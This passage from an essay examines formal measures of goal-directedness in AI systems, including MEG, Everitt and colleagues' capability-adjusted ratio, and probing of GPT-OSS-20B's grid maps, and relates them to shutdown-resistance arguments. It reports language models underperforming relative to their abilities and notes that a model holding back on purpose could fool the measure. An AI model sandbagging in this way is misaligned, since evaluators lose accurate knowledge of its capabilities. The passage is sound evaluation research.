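$$\frac{\text{best value}-\text{value of the action taken}}{\text{best value}}$$

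Wentworth objected that adding a constant to every value changes this fraction but leaves the system's preferences unchanged. If the two available actions are worth 2 and 1, and the system takes the worse one, the fraction is 1/2. Adding 8 to both values makes them 10 and 9, and the fraction becomes 1/10. More broadly, he argued that Shimi could have written many other formulas that looked just as plausible, which showed that nobody yet understood the concept well enough to pick one.

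Shimi accepted the criticism, and *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* gives this definition as an example of formalizing in haste. Shimi also admitted being wrong to argue that one could clarify goal-directedness without looking at what people need the concept for.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed formula so far. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

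To predict anything from a goal, one needs to know how good the system is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid assuming a level of skill. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the skill. They then use whichever of these policies predicts the system best:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{q}\;E_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log q(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

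Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function, and q ranges over the predicting policies. The sum covers all the system's decisions D. Pa<sub>D</sub> is what the decision directly depends on, such as what the system can see, and |D| is the number of options.

Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally often the left or the right. It can see the cheese and goes one way or the other. For a single decision like this one, the predicting policies have the form

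$$q(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}}$$

where s is the situation, d is an option, and β represents skill. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, then β = 0 predicts a coin toss, β = 1.1 predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese three times in four, and as β grows without limit the prediction approaches certainty. The best β is the one that matches the mouse's actual success rate. With logarithms to base 2, the scores are:

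| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | log₂(1 ÷ ½) | 1 bit |
| Three times in four | ¾ log₂(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.44 − 0.25 | about 0.19 bits |
| Half the time | log₂(½ ÷ ½) | 0 bits |
| Never | log₂(1 ÷ ½) | 1 bit |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms. On their scale the first mouse scores 0.69, and 0.19 is the score of a mouse that succeeds four times in five.)

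A mouse that never goes towards the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always does, because consistently avoiding cheese isn't due to chance either. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who would rather call this negative goal-directedness can multiply the score by −1 when a system does worse than chance.

A mouse that is right three times in four scores only 0.19 bits because the score measures the evidence from a single choice. Over a hundred choices the evidence comes to about 19 bits, so the mouse's behaviour would typically be roughly half a million times more probable if it pursues cheese with that skill than if it moves at random.

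MacDermott and colleagues proved several things about the measure:

- Multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number, or adding a constant, does not change the score. Doubling the value of cheese just halves the best β. Shimi's explainability formula lacked this property.
- The score is never below zero. It is zero for a system that acts at random, and its maximum is the sum of the logarithms of the numbers of options, which a system reaches if it always takes a uniquely best (or uniquely worst) course.
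- A system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't affect.
- If a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome.

The last result means that evidence of a system's goal for next week should already appear in its effects on tomorrow, so researchers don't have to wait a week to find it. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the system has any goals beyond tomorrow, which matters for the shutdown argument.

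Suppose a robot controls a panel of ten switches, where each switch is a decision with two options and the goal is to have as many on as possible. If the robot turns all ten on, MEG and Yudkowsky's measure both give 10 bits. If it turns all ten off, MEG still gives 10 bits, but Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.

If nobody knows what a system might be pursuing, researchers can use the highest MEG score across a class of utility functions. In a test on a small grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues used a neural network to search for the highest-scoring function. As they made the policies more random, scores fell both for the grid's actual reward and for the best function the network found. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and four down the last column. The score for the actual reward fell because a larger goal is easier to reach,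 so reaching it is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. The score for the best function stayed high because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those were the only goals.

### What the score depends on

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on which variables the user chooses and how finely they are divided. If the user lists one way of going towards the cheese and three ways of going away from it, a mouse that always goes towards it scores 2 bits instead of 1 for the same behavior. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. This is Shah's problem again, and the measure avoids it only if the user leaves the actions out of the list of possible targets. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it would not be very insightful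 to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text.

The score also depends on the situations an agent encounters. A mouse that turns right out of habit scores 0 bits if the cheese is equally often on either side, but 1 bit if the cheese is always on the right. Even two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places.

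Filan's liver example shows a different weakness in the formula. If a user lists "work" and "fail" as the liver's options and Filan's income as the target, a liver that always works scores 1 bit. The formula compares the goal only with random guessing. Dennett's idea suggests also comparing it with a mechanical description, and a doctor can predict what a healthy liver will do without mentioning money. Laurent Orseau and colleagues had already made this comparison. In toy environments, their method classed something that ran in circles as a device and something that headed straight for a particular zone as an agent.

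MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating the score as evidence of goal-directedness based on the chosen variables. A low score may mean only that nobody thought of the right variable.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

A mouse may reach the cheese only three times in four because it isn't trying very hard, or because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, complain that earlier measures mixed up these two cases. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has towards a given goal, and they measure it as

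$$GD=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its capabilities}-\text{random performance}}$$

Two mice could both reach the cheese three times in four for different reasons. One always follows its sense of smell, which is wrong a quarter of the time. The other has a perfect sense of smell but sometimes wanders off.

| | Faulty nose, always follows it | Perfect nose, sometimes wanders |
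|---|---|---|
| Best it could do | 3/4 | 1 |
| GD | (3/4 − 1/2)/(3/4 − 1/2) = 1 | (3/4 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2) = 1/2 |
| MEG, if the decision depends on where the cheese is | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| MEG, if the decision depends on what the mouse smells | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |

In the last row, the older measure, MEG, does better than the complaint suggests. It can distinguish the two mice, but only if the user already knows what each one smells.

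Everitt and colleagues had to find out what each language model was capable of, so they used tasks that divide into smaller ones and tested the model on those first. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each built from the two blocks that seemed tallest when heights were estimated with errors of that size.

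With five blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 centimetres, and the best pair averages 17.5. If a model's errors would limit it to an average of 17.2, and its actual towers averaged 16.1, its score would be (16.1 − 15)/(17.2 − 15) = 1/2.

Another task was to divide the blocks, whose heights were given, into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third task, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions. The fourth task combined all of these. Everitt and colleagues ran each task and subtask 30 times per model with three, four and five blocks.

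The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest for goal-directedness, but even they seemed to use slightly less than their full abilities when measuring blocks, though the difference was within the margin of error. Most other models fell clearly short of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

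The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly in the same order on a test of how often they would rebuild a 15-block tower that kept falling down. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it, so greater skill did not always mean a higher score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities allowed.

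Developers have long since replaced the models tested here. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often made up the environment's responses, which made systematic testing difficult. The 2025 ranking is therefore not a guide to current agents.

The measure also assumes that models try harder on the small tasks than on the large ones. A model that held back equally on both would look less capable than it is, and could score 1. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about goals that nobody assigned. A model that cuts its measurements short may be pursuing something else, such as the brevity its developers trained into it.

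### Goals at any grain

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Somebody who says a mouse wants the cheese might mean it wants that particular piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. The mouse might want to eat the cheese now, or be content to claim it and eat it later. Adding or removing a detail gives a different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which one the mouse has. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

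The formulas differ on how broadly to describe a goal. Suppose the mouse faces four doors, with cheddar behind one, brie behind another and nothing behind the other two, and it always goes to the cheddar. On MEG, it scores 2 bits for the goal "cheddar" but only 1 bit for "any cheese", because the best prediction for "any cheese" divides the probability equally between the two doors with cheese. On Shimi's measure of focus, a broader goal always scores at least as high as a narrower one, so the mouse can't score lower for "any cheese" than for "cheddar".

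An experimenter can settle some of these questions by changing the corridor. If the door to the cheddar is locked and the mouse goes to the brie, "cheddar only" was too narrow. Collman's similar proposal for the bananas was to define a goal over many environments, including ones with no bananas and an easy win at chess. Such tests can never reduce the possible goals to one, because people can always add another detail that no test has varied. But a developer deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a company's files may not need to know its exact goal, only whether it would delete the files.

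Rajcic and Søgaard also offer a weaker, technical objection. They imagine the corridor without cheese. Every policy, including wandering at random, is then equally good at getting cheese, and they say the definition therefore makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence.

The formula does not have this consequence. With no cheese, every policy has the same average utility, and the most random policy with that average is a coin toss. The only possible prediction is then the random guess that the formula subtracts, so the score is 0 for every possible behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard grant this in a footnote, but reply that since 0 is also the highest possible score there, all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. They are equal only because none of them provides evidence of a goal. The example is a bigger problem for the ratio of Everitt and colleagues,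 which becomes 0/0.

In a further example, two mice each watch what the other does. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal models behind MEG assume a single agent, and that models in which agents reason about each other quickly become too large to compute. A user could treat the second mouse as part of the environment, but the score would then not cover how the first mouse responds if the second changes its strategy. They would rather watch many agents interact in realistic simulations, but they accept the existing measures as tools if users state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

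### Looking inside the agent

All these measures use only behaviour. In 2024 Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera proposed looking at a network's activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained some models with a sparse training signal and others with a dense one, then trained a classifier to tell the two apart from their activations, on the assumption that sparseness corresponds to goal-directedness. This avoids having to define a goal. But if the assumption is wrong, the classifier could detect sparse training accurately without detecting goal-directedness.

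Rajcic and Søgaard think such methods face a deeper difficulty, because different networks can pursue the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify a network's task from its weights. This is limited evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations, because networks with very different weights can still compute the same thing.

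*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

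Some grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe was right about 70% of the time. Its map was imprecise but usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions.

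With these maps, Arghal and colleagues checked whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given what it seemed to believe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This is like judging the mouse with the faulty nose by what it smelled. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), so the map can't be an exact copy of whatever guided them. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each blurry position to a single square.

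After the model reasoned, the accuracy of a map probe fell from about 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a different kind of probe, which identified the model's next move, rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model seemed to lose some of its information about the grid as it settled on a move.

None of this proves that the model uses the map, because a probe may find information that plays no part in the decision. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

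### Applying Carnap's questions

We sorted Carnap's difficulties by asking whether informal analysis could have caught a fault, whether the numbers could be checked against independent cases, whether repairs added by hand what the formula was meant to supply, and whether waiting would have helped.

Shimi's four numbers do badly on the first. Adding a constant shouldn't change them, which is clear without a theory of goals, and Wentworth noticed from the formula alone that it does. MEG passes that test but fails another informal one. Filan had already published the liver example in 2018, and trying it would have shown that beating random guesses is too low a standard. The measure of Everitt and colleagues does better because it began with a distinction between ability and effort that anyone can make in ordinary words.

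On independent cases, MEG is in a stronger position than c\* was. Anybody can watch the mouse for another hundred choices and see whether the cheese hypothesis still predicts them 19 bits better than chance, but this doesn't show whether 19 bits of prediction amount to having a goal. Everitt and colleagues can check only the order in which their measure ranks the models, which mostly agreed with their other tests. They could go further by training a model to stop measuring early and seeing whether its score falls by the right amount, much as Højmark and colleagues tested their measure of reward-seeking on models whose aims they knew. The maps of Arghal and colleagues can easily be checked against the real grid, but there is not yet a comparable check on the claim that the model acts on them.

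The measures divide differently on the question about repairs. MEG needs little help when somebody has already named the goal. If the goal is unknown, the user has to list the variables it might concern, which is much of what the user wanted to discover. Xu and Rivera's classifier fails more plainly, because they decided before measuring anything that sparse training means having a goal. Everitt and colleagues correct for ability using separate tests, so the correction doesn't depend on their opinion of how hard a model was trying. The 2026 study's correction for mistaken beliefs is sound for a similar reason. The researchers trained the map probes on what was in each square, without using the model's moves, so they could not adjust a map to excuse a bad step.

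Waiting to formalize would have helped Shimi, who later started from the concept's uses, such as explaining which systems would resist shutdown. It would have helped MEG less. Because MacDermott and colleagues had published an exact formula, a reader can work out in a few lines of arithmetic what it implies about the missing cheese. A longer informal debate would not have settled how finely to describe a goal, just as informal debate did not settle which predicates are projectible.

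The commenter of 2021 would probably still not be satisfied. None of the measures yet makes the standard arguments work, because nobody has shown that systems with high scores tend to resist shutdown or gather resources. The grids with keys show how carefully this would have to be tested. Someone who saw only the grids with doors would conclude that the model fetched keys because they helped it reach its goal, and would miss that it was drawn to keys whether or not they helped.
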